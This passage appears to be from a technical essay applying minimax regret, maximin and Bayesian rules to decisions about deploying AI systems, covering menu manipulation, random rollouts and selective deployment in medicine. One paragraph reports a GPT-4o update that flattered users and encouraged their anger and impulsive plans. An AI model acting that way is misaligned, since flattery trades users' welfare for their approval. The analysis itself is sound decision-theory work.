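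If the only options are the status quo and deployment to all, and γ is 2, the largest regret is 10.3 points of egalitarian-equivalent welfare for the status quo and 7.9 for deployment. Minimax regret therefore favours deployment, while maximin favours the status quo. A regret of 7.9 is as bad as taking 7.9 points of welfare from every person in a society where everyone starts at 54.5.

### Why limit regret?

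Manski argues that if a choice's largest regret is small, that choice is close to the best available one whatever the truth turns out to be. Maximin, which ignores possible gains, offers no such guarantee. Maximin and minimax regret are sure to agree if the best attainable welfare is the same in every state, since regret is then a constant minus welfare. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests that the largest regret can also be read as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for a wrong decision.

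Regret also leaves out harms that the decision maker cannot influence. In the flood example, where maximin ranks deployment and the status quo equally, both options have zero regret if the flood occurs, so minimax regret still ranks deployment higher.

In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) compared the two approaches on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. The lowest average any rule could achieve is 0.325.

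The choice under minimax regret still depends on which states are listed. Suppose the only options are the status quo and restriction to group A, and the list includes the hidden fault that would lower group A to 45. Restriction then has a largest regret of 10.6, compared with 6.3 for the status quo, so one far-fetched state is enough to rule out restriction, as it was under maximin.

The choice between the status quo and deployment to all also depends on inequality aversion, γ. Minimax regret favours deployment until γ reaches about 2.3, while maximin switches to the status quo at about 0.86.

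The two rules disagree on real data from Job Corps. The table gives the largest regret, in dollars per hour, for a planner who must offer the programme to everyone or to nobody. These values are calculated from Zambrano's bounds on the ee of wages.

| Method | γ | Regret without programme | Regret with programme | Minimax-regret choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Manski | 0 | 6.6 | 4.6 | Programme | Programme |
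| Horowitz and Manski | 2 | 4.5 | 5.2 | No programme | No programme |
| Lee | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Programme | No programme |
| Lee | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Programme | No programme |
| Chen and Flores | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Programme | Programme |
| Chen and Flores | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | Programme | Programme |

With Lee's bounds and γ = 2, a decision-maker using maximin rejects the programme to avoid a possible loss of 10 cents an hour, although the possible gain is $1.10.

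### How the menu changes the choice

Regret depends on the best available option, so adding or removing an option can change the regret of all the others. The table shows each option's largest regret on three menus.

| Option | Status quo and deployment only | All four options | Restriction ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Deploy to all | 7.9 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Restrict to A | – | 3.9 | – |
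| Modify | – | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Restriction has the smallest maximum regret when all four options are available. Including it also reverses the order of the status quo and deployment to all. In the bad state, the best option is now restriction, at 60.9, instead of the status quo, at 54.5, so deployment's regret rises from 7.9 to 14.2. The status quo's largest regret stays at 10.3 because it occurs in the good state, where deployment is still the best option.

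If the law forbids restriction, minimax regret favours the modified system. The decision maker has to recalculate the regrets after any such change in the available options. If modification were also ruled out, the original four-option regrets would favour the status quo, but the recalculated regrets would favour deployment.

At γ = 2, restriction wins on every menu drawn from these four options that includes it, and modification wins on every menu that includes it but not restriction. These choices are less fragile than the ranking of the status quo and deployment, but they depend on γ. At γ = 3, modification narrowly beats restriction on the full menu (5.0 to 5.2).

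### Steering the result with new variants

Someone who controls the menu can exploit this. Suppose a product team wants to deploy the original system to everyone, which has the largest regret of the four options. The team proposes a risky new variant that would put everyone at 77 in the good state and everyone at 30 in the bad one. Nobody would choose the variant, whose largest regret is 30.9. But it raises the best score in the good state from 64.8 to 77, and the other regrets become:

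- status quo: 22.5
- deploy to all: 14.2
- restrict to A: 16.1
- modify: 16.3

Full deployment of the original system has gone from last place to first. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly better than all the others in at least one state, it is always possible to design a new option that makes the original option the minimax-regret choice without being chosen itself.

Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its annual decisions about which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects in which the rule selects only Y when X, Y and Z are available, but selects both X and Y when Z is not. Whether the firm proposing X wins a contract then depends on whether another firm submits Z, even though Z will lose.

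New infrastructure projects take time and money to design, but an AI developer can produce a new variant by fine-tuning a model or changing its prompt, and may have dozens to choose from. The team that builds the variants often also runs the evaluation, so it may influence both the options being compared and the list of possible states of the world used to compare them.

This kind of steering has limits, because an added option changes the regrets only if it is strictly better than everything else on the menu in some state. Minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive, and *Maximin Safety* (2015) derives this immunity from one of the rule's axioms. A reviewer can concentrate on the options that set the best score in each state and ask whether the organisation would release them. Fixing the menu before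 anyone sees the results would also help.

Anderson and Zachary consider measuring regret from the median option in each state instead of the best, because one extreme option has little effect on a median. In the example, restriction would still win after the team added the risky variant. But copies of an option can shift the median, though they don't affect ordinary regret, so median regret is a poor remedy where variants are easy to create. If the team added three near-identical versions of full deployment to the original four options, full deployment would be the median in both states and would win with a regret of zero.

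### What the rule keeps and gives up

Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which forbids rejecting an option from one menu and then choosing it from a larger menu that contains all the same options. Here, the rule rejected full deployment from the original menu but selected it after the team added the risky variant.

Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) unified earlier attempts to identify the principles behind minimax regret. Stoye treats violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as a sign of ambiguity, because when the decision maker knows the state of the world, minimax regret selects the best option and adding an inferior one changes nothing.

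The rule satisfies a weaker version of the principle, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Adding options that are not strictly best in any state cannot change the choice among the existing ones, unless the rule then chooses only new options. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this axiom, together with Stoye's framework, to characterise a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret.

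Minimax regret also satisfies an axiom called independence, which maximin violates. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the decision maker's choice takes effect or a fixed third option replaces it. Independence requires that this not affect the choice. Let the third option score 90 in the bad state and 20 in the good one. Averaged over the coin toss, the status quo then scores 72.3 in the bad state and 37.3 in the good one, while deployment to all scores 68.3 and 42.4. Maximin switches from the status quo to deployment because the third option has changed which state is worst. The coin toss halves both regrets, so minimax regret still favours deployment.

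*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites a theorem by Anscombe and Aumann that a decision maker whose preferences satisfy independence and some standard axioms, and whose rankings never depend on the menu of available options, must maximise expected utility. Maximin gives up independence, while minimax regret allows rankings to depend on the menu.

### Manski's defence

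The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because an undesirable option could affect the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replied that Chernoff relied on introspection and never showed that the rule leads to worse outcomes. Manski's principle of "respect for actuality" holds that advice should promote welfare in the choice the decision maker actually faces, so how they would have chosen from a different set of options is irrelevant. When no probabilities are available, the only requirement he considers binding on everyone is to avoid dominated options.

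Manski extends this argument to transitivity, the principle that someone who chooses corn over soy and soy over leaving a field fallow should choose corn over fallow. He imagines a farmer with three identical fields. Corn earns 2 in one state and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and a fallow field earns nothing. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first field, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Planting corn in the first, soy in the second and nothing in the third is intransitive, but it guarantees a total profit of 1 in either state. A farmer following maximin or minimax regret would choose either this plan or another intransitive one with the same guarantee.

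The farmer's example shows that intransitive choices can be sensible when they spread risk. Manski's defence is weaker against steering because it takes the menu as given, while a developer decides what goes on the menu. The organisation could face the larger menu with the risky variant, so Chernoff's objection concerns a real decision, and the rule offers no guidance on it.

### A gap in the case for the egalitarian equivalent

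Menu dependence also causes a problem for the theorem that justifies applying decision rules to the ee. Zambrano assumes that the evaluator has a complete and transitive ranking of all prospects. Minimax regret does not provide such a ranking, as the following ees for three system variants show.

| Variant | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 40 | 60 | 50 |
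| Z | 50 | 40 | 60 |

If only X and Y are available, X's largest regret is 10 and Y's is 20, so the rule selects X. By the same reasoning, it selects Y over Z and Z over X. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no preference ordering can represent a rule like this. The rule requires a choice function, which specifies what to choose from each menu. Maximin gives every option a score that does not depend on the menu, so the theorem does cover it.

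The proof replaces each unequal prospect with an equal counterpart, in which everyone receives the egalitarian-equivalent welfare in every state. Without transitivity, the evaluator cannot infer the ranking of the original prospects from the ranking of their counterparts.

A different argument can close the gap for a fixed menu:

1. Add each option's equal counterpart to the menu. No counterpart is better than its original in any state. By independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, the choice among the originals stays the same, unless the counterparts displace them all.
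2. An original and its counterpart are equally good in every state. An evaluator who accepts dominance should therefore be willing to choose both or neither, which means the counterparts cannot displace the originals.
3. Remove the originals. By the same axiom, the choice among the counterparts stays the same.
4. The menu now contains no inequality, so the evaluator applies the rule for one person, which is to minimise the largest regret in the ee.

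This argument requires an axiom that does not appear in Zambrano's theorem, although anyone who uses minimax regret already accepts it. The conclusion is also narrower, since it supports choosing restriction from a menu of four options but not a general claim that the status quo is better or worse for society than deployment. An organisation that reports a minimax-regret decision should therefore also report the menu.

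### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian avoids menu dependence by giving the bad state a probability p and maximising expected ee. At γ = 2, expected ee is 64.8 − 18.1p for deployment to all and 54.5 for the status quo, so deployment is better if p is below about 0.57. Adding restriction to the menu may introduce a better choice, since deployment beats restriction only if p is below about 0.22, but it does not change the threshold between deployment and the status quo.

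The Bayesian only needs to judge whether p is above or below 0.57. With these two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as a Bayesian who sets p at one half, even though it uses no probabilities. Both favour deployment because the possible gain of 10.3 is larger than the possible loss of 7.9.

With more options, minimax regret can make choices that no probabilities would support. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios:

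| Option | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cost in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest loss in each scenario is zero, so these losses are also the regrets. Minimax regret selects x, whose largest regret is 4. But x doesn't have the lowest expected loss under any probabilities of the scenarios, because choosing between y and z by a fair coin toss gives expected losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, each lower than x's loss.

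Anderson and Zachary also prove a more general result about rules that minimise some continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. With at least three options, any such rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A developer who wants a regret-based rule that nobody can manipulate by adding or removing irrelevant options therefore has to choose as a Bayesian would.

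Manski objects that the probabilities may have no credible basis. Manski (2023) points out in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that axiomatic decision theory tests whether choices are consistent with one another, not whether the beliefs behind them are realistic. If nobody has data on group B, one evaluator might put p at 0.4 and another at 0.7. Both would be consistent, but they would make opposite decisions. Stating a probability opens it to challenge, whereas the influence of a menu is easy to overlook, but stating it does not make it better founded.

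A compromise is to use a range of probabilities and minimise the largest expected regret, which statisticians call Γ-minimax regret. If the evidence puts p between 0.4 and 0.9, the largest expected regret is 6.2 for the status quo and 7.1 for deployment, which favours the status quo. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, the figures are 8.2 and 5.5, which favours deployment. A range from 0 to 1 gives ordinary minimax regret, and a single value gives the Bayesian rule. This method lets weak evidence affect the decision, but the result can still depend on which other options are on the menu.

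Inequality aversion can make a Bayesian less cautious. Suppose half of a population is at 20 and half at 60, so the mean is 40 and the ee at γ = 2 is 30. An innovation has a 45% chance of putting everyone at 60 and otherwise puts everyone at 20. Its expected mean and expected ee are both 38. An evaluator who cares only about averages rejects it because 38 is below 40, while an inequality-averse evaluator accepts it because 38 is above 30. Zambrano proves that when each person has only two possible outcomes and the status quo is known, an inequality-averse Bayesian accepts every innovation that an inequality-neutral one accepts, and sometimes others too.

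### Giving harm more weight than missed benefit

Minimax regret treats a point lost by releasing a harmful system the same as a point lost by withholding a helpful one. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it can multiply the regret of wrongly deploying by a weight k. In the two-option case, deployment's largest regret is then 7.9k, and minimax regret selects the status quo once k exceeds about 1.3.

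In 2012, the economist Aleksey Tetenov studied this kind of asymmetric regret for a choice between a known status quo and an innovation tested on a finite sample. His analysis can be used to measure the caution built into ordinary hypothesis tests. Suppose the estimated effect follows a bell curve around the true effect, and the planner adopts the innovation only if a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level. The largest expected loss from wrongly rejecting the innovation is then about 102 times the largest expected loss from wrongly adopting it. A planner who minimises the largest weighted regret would use this test only if k were about 102. With equal weights, the planner would adopt the innovation whenever the estimate was positive.

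Few people who want caution about AI would defend a weight of 102, particularly if the status quo also harms people. A weight of 2 or 3 is easier to defend and would be enough to keep the status quo in the example. The weight reflects a view about responsibility for harm, while γ reflects a view about inequality, so the decision maker should state them separately.

More recently, Toru Kitagawa, Sokbae Lee and Chen Qiu proposed applying a nonlinear function to regret, such as its square. Squaring gives a rare, large error more weight than frequent small ones with the same average, but it does not favour the status quo. It also cannot change the choice in the running example, because the regrets there are known exactly and squaring keeps them in the same order.

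### When large samples settle the choice

The choice between the Bayesian and minimax-regret criteria matters less as evidence improves. If the evidence reveals the true state, both select the option with the highest ee, as does maximin. When the evidence is incomplete, the evaluator can estimate the ee under each of two options and choose the one with the higher estimate. Zambrano shows that this "plug-in" rule becomes optimal by both criteria as the sample grows, provided that unlimited data would reveal the state.

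The proof focuses on cases where the two options are almost equally good, because a large sample makes the better option obvious in any other case. It assumes a correctly specified statistical model, an efficient estimator and, for the Bayesian result, a prior that does not rule out these cases. The rule does not require the difference to be statistically significant.

Zambrano applies the rule to the microcredit trials and finds that the loans pass only in Morocco. The Mongolian sample had only 961 observations, so treating it as large is a strong assumption.

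The result does not help if group B's outcome is only partially identified. It can also fail if the model is wrong. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study decisions in which a planner estimates each person's risk and treats those above a threshold, as a hospital might with a sepsis model. The largest regret falls to zero as the sample grows if the model is correct and the thresholds are right, but if the model is misspecified, it commonly stays above zero however many records the planner collects.

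## Deploying to a random share of users

So far the decision maker has had to choose one option for everyone. A developer can also give the system to a random share of users and leave the rest with the status quo. Manski calls this diversified or fractional treatment and compares it to holding both stocks and bonds when nobody knows which will do better.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical disease, x-pox. Everyone catches it, and nobody survives without effective treatment. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will certainly live. The community can spread the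 risk this way even though no single patient can. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course. The even split is the minimax-regret choice.

### Why minimax regret splits the population

Let A and B stand for two treatments here, not for groups of users. Mean welfare would be α if everyone got A and β if everyone got B. If a random share δ gets B, mean welfare is α + (β − α)δ, and the planner can go wrong in two ways:

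- If B is better, the people left with A lose out, and regret is (β − α)(1 − δ).
- If A is better, the people given B lose out, and regret is (α − β)δ.

Suppose the evidence puts α between L_A and U_A, and β between L_B and U_B. The first regret can then be as large as (U_B − L_A)(1 − δ), and the second as large as (U_A − L_B)δ. Raising δ shrinks the first and increases the second. The planner can therefore keep reducing whichever is larger until the two are equal, which gives Manski's formula for the share that should get B:

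δ = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

If neither treatment dominates, both differences are positive and the share lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that each treatment's best case can coincide with the other's worst case. When that is impossible, Manski replaces the two differences with the largest amounts by which B could beat A and A could beat B.

In the running example, an evaluator who cares only about the mean chooses between full deployment and restricting the system to one group. Relative to restriction, full deployment gains 2 points in the good state and loses 4 in the bad one, so fully deploying to a random 2 / (2 + 4), or one third, of users minimizes the largest regret. That regret is 1.3 points, compared with 2 for restriction and 4 for full deployment. One third is also the probability of the bad state at which a Bayesian would switch between these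 options, because both values equal the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.

A Bayesian who maximises expected mean welfare has no reason to split users between the system and the status quo, except at exactly that probability. Each additional user who gets the system changes expected mean welfare by the same amount, so if adding one user raises it, giving the system to everyone raises it most. A maximin decision-maker does not split users either if welfare under the status quo is known.

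### What a split costs

For the mean, a split scores the weighted average of the two options. The egalitarian equivalent of a split is lower than that, because people who were alike end up at different levels. If a share δ gets the system, Zambrano calculates the ee in each state as

ee(δ) = f⁻¹[δ f(ee with the system) + (1 − δ) f(ee without it)]

A concave f has a convex inverse, so the result is below the weighted average of the two ees in every state where they differ. In the running example at γ = 2, giving the system to half of all users scores 50.3 in the bad state and 59.2 in the good state, compared with weighted averages of 50.6 and 59.7.

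Zambrano's Theorem 3.1 shows how each decision rule responds when the evidence leaves several states possible:

- **Bayesian:** everyone gets the option with the higher expected ee. A split scores below the weighted average in every state, so its expected score must be below that of the better option.
- **Maximin:** everyone gets the option with the higher ee in the worst state, provided that both options have their worst case in the same state.
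- **Minimax regret:** a share of users gets the system, chosen so that regret is equal in two extreme states. In one, the system is at its best and the status quo at its worst. In the other, the reverse is true.

The proof of the third result compares the two regrets as the share grows. Regret in the state that is worst for the system starts at zero and rises continuously, while regret in the state that is best for it falls continuously and reaches zero when everyone has the system. The two curves therefore cross once. At any other share, moving slightly towards the crossing lowers the larger regret, so the share at the crossing is best.

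The table applies this to the running example at γ = 2, with only the status quo and full deployment to mix.

| Share with the system | ee, bad state | Regret, bad state | ee, good state | Regret, good state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 0 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | 52.3 | 2.2 | 56.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.57 | 49.7 | 4.8 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 48.4 | 6.1 | 61.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 7.9 | 64.8 | 0 |

Under minimax regret, the best share of users is about 0.57, and the largest regret is 4.8 points. Without the penalty for unequal treatment, the share would be almost the same and the largest regret would be 4.5 points.

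A random rollout is still a poor choice if the developer can restrict the system to group A. On the full menu, restriction has a largest regret of only 3.9, while the rollout's regret rises to 11.1 because restriction would have scored 60.9 in the bad state. The rollout withholds the system from 43% of group A, who are known to gain, and exposes 57% of group B to possible harm. The developer would do better to randomise only within group B, where the effect is uncertain. Giving the system to everyone in group A and about 19% of group B has a largest regret of 3.3, slightly lower than that of restriction. Adding such mixtures to the menu does not change the regret of other options, since a mixture never scores above the best of the options it combines.

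Sometimes inequality aversion removes the case for splitting. Suppose that in the x-pox example a death scores zero and γ is 2. The ee is then zero if anyone dies, so saving half the population is no better than saving nobody, and every share has the same largest regret. With a less inequality-averse f, such as the square root, saving half the population gives an ee one quarter as high as saving everyone, and minimax regret again picks the even split.

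Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, had already found that minimax regret splits the population in many problems with nonlinear welfare. There, welfare can be a curved function of the population mean, which may reflect caution about society's total, and a Bayesian with such a welfare function may also split the population. Zambrano's curvature comes from differences between people, so it gives a Bayesian another reason not to split the population.

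### Whether inequality aversion favours a larger release

Zambrano's Proposition 3.2 concerns an innovation that may work for everyone or for no one. Each person either succeeds or fails, and the evaluator knows how many succeed under the status quo. Under minimax regret, an evaluator who is averse to inequality gives the innovation to a larger share of people than one who is not.

Suppose half of all people succeed now, failure scores close to 0, success scores 1, and f is the square root. An evaluator who uses the mean values the status quo at 0.5. The innovation could gain 0.5 or lose 0.5, so deploying it to a share of 0.5 equalises the regrets in the two states. For the inequality-averse evaluator, the average of f is 0.5, and squaring it gives an egalitarian-equivalent welfare of 0.25. The innovation could then gain 0.75 or lose only 0.25, so the share that equalises the regrets rises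 to 0.75, with a regret of 0.23 in either state.

The share rises because the status quo is unequal, while everyone who gets the innovation ends up in the same position whether it works or fails. Inequality aversion therefore counts only against the status quo.

The opposite happens when the uncertainty concerns people who are already worse off. In the running example, failure would push group B further below group A. With only the status quo and full deployment to mix, the share falls as inequality aversion rises:

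| γ | Possible gain from deployment | Possible loss | Share with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 0.37 |

The possible gain hardly changes, while the possible loss grows from nothing to almost 15 points. A developer cannot conclude from Proposition 3.2 that concern for equality supports a wider release. That depends on whether a failure would bring everyone down to a similar level or widen an existing gap.

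Job Corps, the American training programme, shows movement in both directions. With partial offers allowed, Zambrano finds that minimax regret would give the programme to these shares of applicants:

| Method of bounding wages | γ = 0 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Manski | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Lee | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Chen and Flores | 1 | 1 |

Under the Horowitz and Manski bounds, raising γ lowers the programme's best case by $3.40 an hour, from $12 to $8.60, but lowers the worst case without the programme by only $1.30. The possible gain therefore shrinks, and the possible loss grows. Under Lee's bounds the reverse happens, so the share of people given the programme rises. (The bounds as Zambrano prints them, rounded to ten cents, give a share of about 0.93 instead of 0.95.) Under the Chen and Flores bounds, the programme is better throughout, so everybody gets it.

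The choice of bounds matters more here than the choice of γ. At γ = 2, an evaluator who accepts only the weakest assumptions would offer the programme to 42% of applicants, and one who accepts the strongest would offer it to all of them. Better evidence or stronger assumptions eventually push the share to 0% or 100%, because there is no reason to diversify once the bounds show which option is better.

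### Treating like people differently

Under a random rollout, two users whom the developer cannot tell apart may get different treatment by chance. Manski has found that people accept diversification in investment and production but often object to it in the treatment of human beings, citing the principle that equals should be treated equally.

He replies that the principle has two senses, ex ante and ex post. Random deployment treats people equally ex ante, because everyone has the same chance of getting the system, but unequally ex post, because only some people get it. In the x-pox example, insisting on ex post equality means accepting that everyone may die.

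Manski grants that democracies usually follow the ex post sense. For instance, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax. But he lists American policies that depart from it, including random tax audits, calls for jury service, and lotteries for green cards and the Vietnam draft. He also points to randomised clinical trials, which medical ethics permits only in a state of "clinical equipoise", when nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Manski considers the term essentially a synonym for ambiguity.

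Most of these precedents are weak support for a rollout. Manski acknowledges that governments did not adopt the audits and lotteries to cope with ambiguity. A court needs only a few jurors and a government issues a limited number of green cards, so some people have to be left out, whereas a developer could usually give its system to everyone. Clinical trials are a closer match, because they too treat people differently because nobody knows which treatment is better. But trial participants generally volunteer, while users may not know they are part of a rollout.

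The ee already reflects the unequal outcomes that a split produces, but not any wrong in treating like people differently. Manski describes this as a deontological concern, one about the act itself and not its consequences. An evaluator who shares it could deduct a fixed number of points from any split. In the running example with two options, the split remains the minimax-regret choice until the deduction exceeds about 3 points, the difference between its largest regret and that of full deployment. Few people would deduct that much for an optional writing assistant, but more might for a pretrial risk tool if one defendant went to jail and another with the same record went home because only one judge had seen a score.

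### Learning from a partial rollout

A random split is also an experiment. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposed a rule for using what it reveals. Each period a new cohort needs treatment, and the planner recalculates the minimax-regret share from the evidence available at that point. If the planner knows how well the status quo performs, the formula simplifies to

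share = (innovation's upper bound − status quo) / (innovation's upper bound − innovation's lower bound)

Manski (2009) gives the example of a school district considering a summer programme before high school. Students currently complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades on time. Nothing is known about the programme at first, so the average for students who take it could be anywhere from 0 to 4. After a year, 90% of them have completed the first of the four grades, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. The range keeps narrowing as results arrive.

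| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new students who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

Manski says an advantage of the rule is that no cohort has to make a sacrifice for later ones, since each gets the best treatment by the minimax-regret standard given what the planner knows. He cautions that the rule does not necessarily minimise the largest regret over all periods combined.

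The rule can also reduce a new treatment's share of patients when early results favor it. In Manski's example of a life-threatening disease, 10% of patients on the new treatment die in the first year, compared with 20% on the old one, yet the share assigned to the new treatment falls from 0.30 to 0.28. This happens because the deaths lower its best case from 5 years of life to 4.5, and the bounds do not reflect the old treatment's worse results over the same period. In another example, about a chronic disease, the new treatment turns out not to be worth its cost. The rule still assigns it to more than half of patients for the first twelve years and stops assigning it only in year 18, though the loss per patient is small, at less than 2% of the old treatment's value.

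A developer could apply the same method to the running example. Suppose a first rollout shows that group B's outcome with the system is at least 25, up from a previous lower bound of 20. The share of users who get the system then rises from 0.57 to 0.79, and once results show that the outcome is at least 29, everyone gets it. If the first rollout instead shows that the outcome is at most 40, the share falls to 0.44. To learn this, the developer has to record who belongs to group B and measure their outcomes.

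These shares are far larger than the samples in most trials. Manski notes that trials for drug approval in the United States typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, when millions of patients may be candidates for it. A sample of that size would also be enough to estimate group B's average outcome fairly precisely, so only diversification, not learning, justifies giving a system to 57% of a large user base.

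Conversely, in the running example, minimax regret would justify starting with 1% of users only if a point lost by wrongly deploying counted about 110 times as much as a point lost by wrongly withholding. That share has a regret of 10.2 points in the good state and 0.09 in the bad one. Starting with 10% would require a weight of about 10. A better defence of a small start is that it may expose harms that nobody thought to list as possible states.

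OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in stages. By the company's account, the new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI then released it to all ChatGPT users. The model turned out to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company began to withdraw it three days later.

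The test had a random sample but measured the wrong outcome. It used users' liking for the model's answers as a surrogate for their welfare, and flattery can make users like answers that do them less good. Under the adaptive rule, the test would have justified a wider release only to the extent that it narrowed the range of possible effects on users' welfare, and it hardly narrowed that range. Manski criticises drug approval on the same grounds. Regulators often judge a drug by early signs such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks, and approval can expand its use from almost no patients to all of them.

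He suggests that regulators make the final trials long enough to measure the outcomes that matter, and meanwhile let the company sell a limited quantity of the drug. An expert board would set bounds on the drug's effectiveness, and the regulator would adjust the limit as results came in. A cap on the number of users could do the same for an AI system. It would be easier to run, because a developer that hosts its own model can assign users at random and withdraw a version within days. Even a long rollout can give misleading results if people who have the system affect the outcomes of people who do not.

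## Restricting the system to some groups

A developer who knows which groups the system serves well can release it to them instead of to a random share of users. In the running example, this means restricting the system to group A, which was the best option on the full menu under both maximin and minimax regret at γ = 2. The restriction protects group B from harm, but it further benefits the group that was already better off.

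### Selective deployment in medicine

Medical algorithms often work less well for groups that are rare in their training data. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three responses. Delayed deployment means holding the system back until it works for every group. Expedited deployment means releasing it to everyone as long as it works for most patients. Selective deployment means releasing it only to the groups it serves well. These correspond to the status quo, deployment to all and restriction in the running example, except that delay is meant to be temporary.

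Vandersluis and Savulescu's first case is breast cancer, which has about 300,000 new cases and almost 45,000 deaths a year in the United States. There is one male patient for every 100 women, and men with the disease are 35% more likely to die from it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prognostic model from the records of almost a million women and released it for women only. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right, because waiting for enough data on men would have denied help to many women, while the restriction left men no worse off than before. A model trained on only a few male records might have recommended the wrong treatment for men and become less accurate for women.

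Their second case is melanoma, with about 100,000 new American cases and almost 8,000 deaths a year. It affects one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned ones. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions, to people of all skin tones in Europe. The underlying model covered 26 conditions, but its training set had only 46 samples of the darkest skin type out of 16,530, and its validation set had one out of 4,146. Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but no public figures show how the app performs in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask who should get the app if it were to help light-skinned patients and harm dark-skinned ones.

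They reject a general release because it would treat harm to dark-skinned patients as acceptable for the sake of helping others. Choosing between delay and restriction is harder, since past injustice is part of the reason the data are missing. Their answer relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, which gives extra but limited weight to benefits for the worse off, so a large enough benefit to light-skinned patients can justify a restricted release. The ee also gives the worse off extra but limited weight when γ is positive and finite, and Zambrano describes a strictly concave f as the prioritarian case.

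Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that developers should tell excluded patients why the system is unavailable to them and when that might change, and should urgently collect the missing data. Excluded patients should also get easier and subsidised access to human diagnosis, from clinicians better trained in how disease appears in different populations. Regulators should check the scientific reason for each restriction and the plan for ending it. Otherwise, companies could save money by building a product for the majority and vaguely promising to include everyone else later. Some groups may be too small for a model ever to be reliable for them.

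All this assumes that the system would harm the excluded group, but lower accuracy alone does not show that it would. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* finds that, in fields such as sepsis diagnosis and cancer detection, AI loses its advantage over clinicians for disadvantaged groups but does not perform significantly worse than the clinicians. That result does not rule out harm, but if a model matches the local clinicians, withholding it protects nobody, and it may still be useful where clinicians are scarce.

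The closest thing to a direct reply is *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* by Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), researchers at the drug company GSK, where Vandersluis also works. They object that selective deployment obviously reduces fairness, and would rather include the disadvantaged group and adjust the test for it. For example, a common stool test for bowel cancer misses more cancers in women, so Sweden refers women for further investigation at 40 micrograms of blood per gram and men at 80. This makes detection more equal but sends more women for colonoscopies that find nothing. Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend the approach only where the test underdiagnoses a group, false alarms do little damage and a clinician checks the result. Adjusting the threshold would not help if the model's output for the group were close to random, because no threshold would separate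 the sick from the healthy.

### Low outcomes, gaps and exclusion

In the running example, restriction raises egalitarian-equivalent welfare from 54.5 to 60.9, although the gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 30. The mean rises from 56 to 64, while the penalty for inequality (the mean minus egalitarian-equivalent welfare) grows from 1.5 points to 3.1. When nobody loses, the penalty can never grow by more than the mean does, because f rises with every person's outcome.

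Group B is still at 40, which is a reason to help group B, but withholding the system from group A would not do that. The ee already gives extra weight to group B being at 40.

An evaluator who objects to the gap itself could subtract k points from the ee for every point of difference between the groups, and would then prefer the status quo to restriction if k were above about 0.63. But the same evaluator would want to take the system away from group A after its release, which would leave 80% of users 10 points worse off and help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Vandersluis and Savulescu use it when they doubt that many people would deny women the Cambridge model because men cannot have it.

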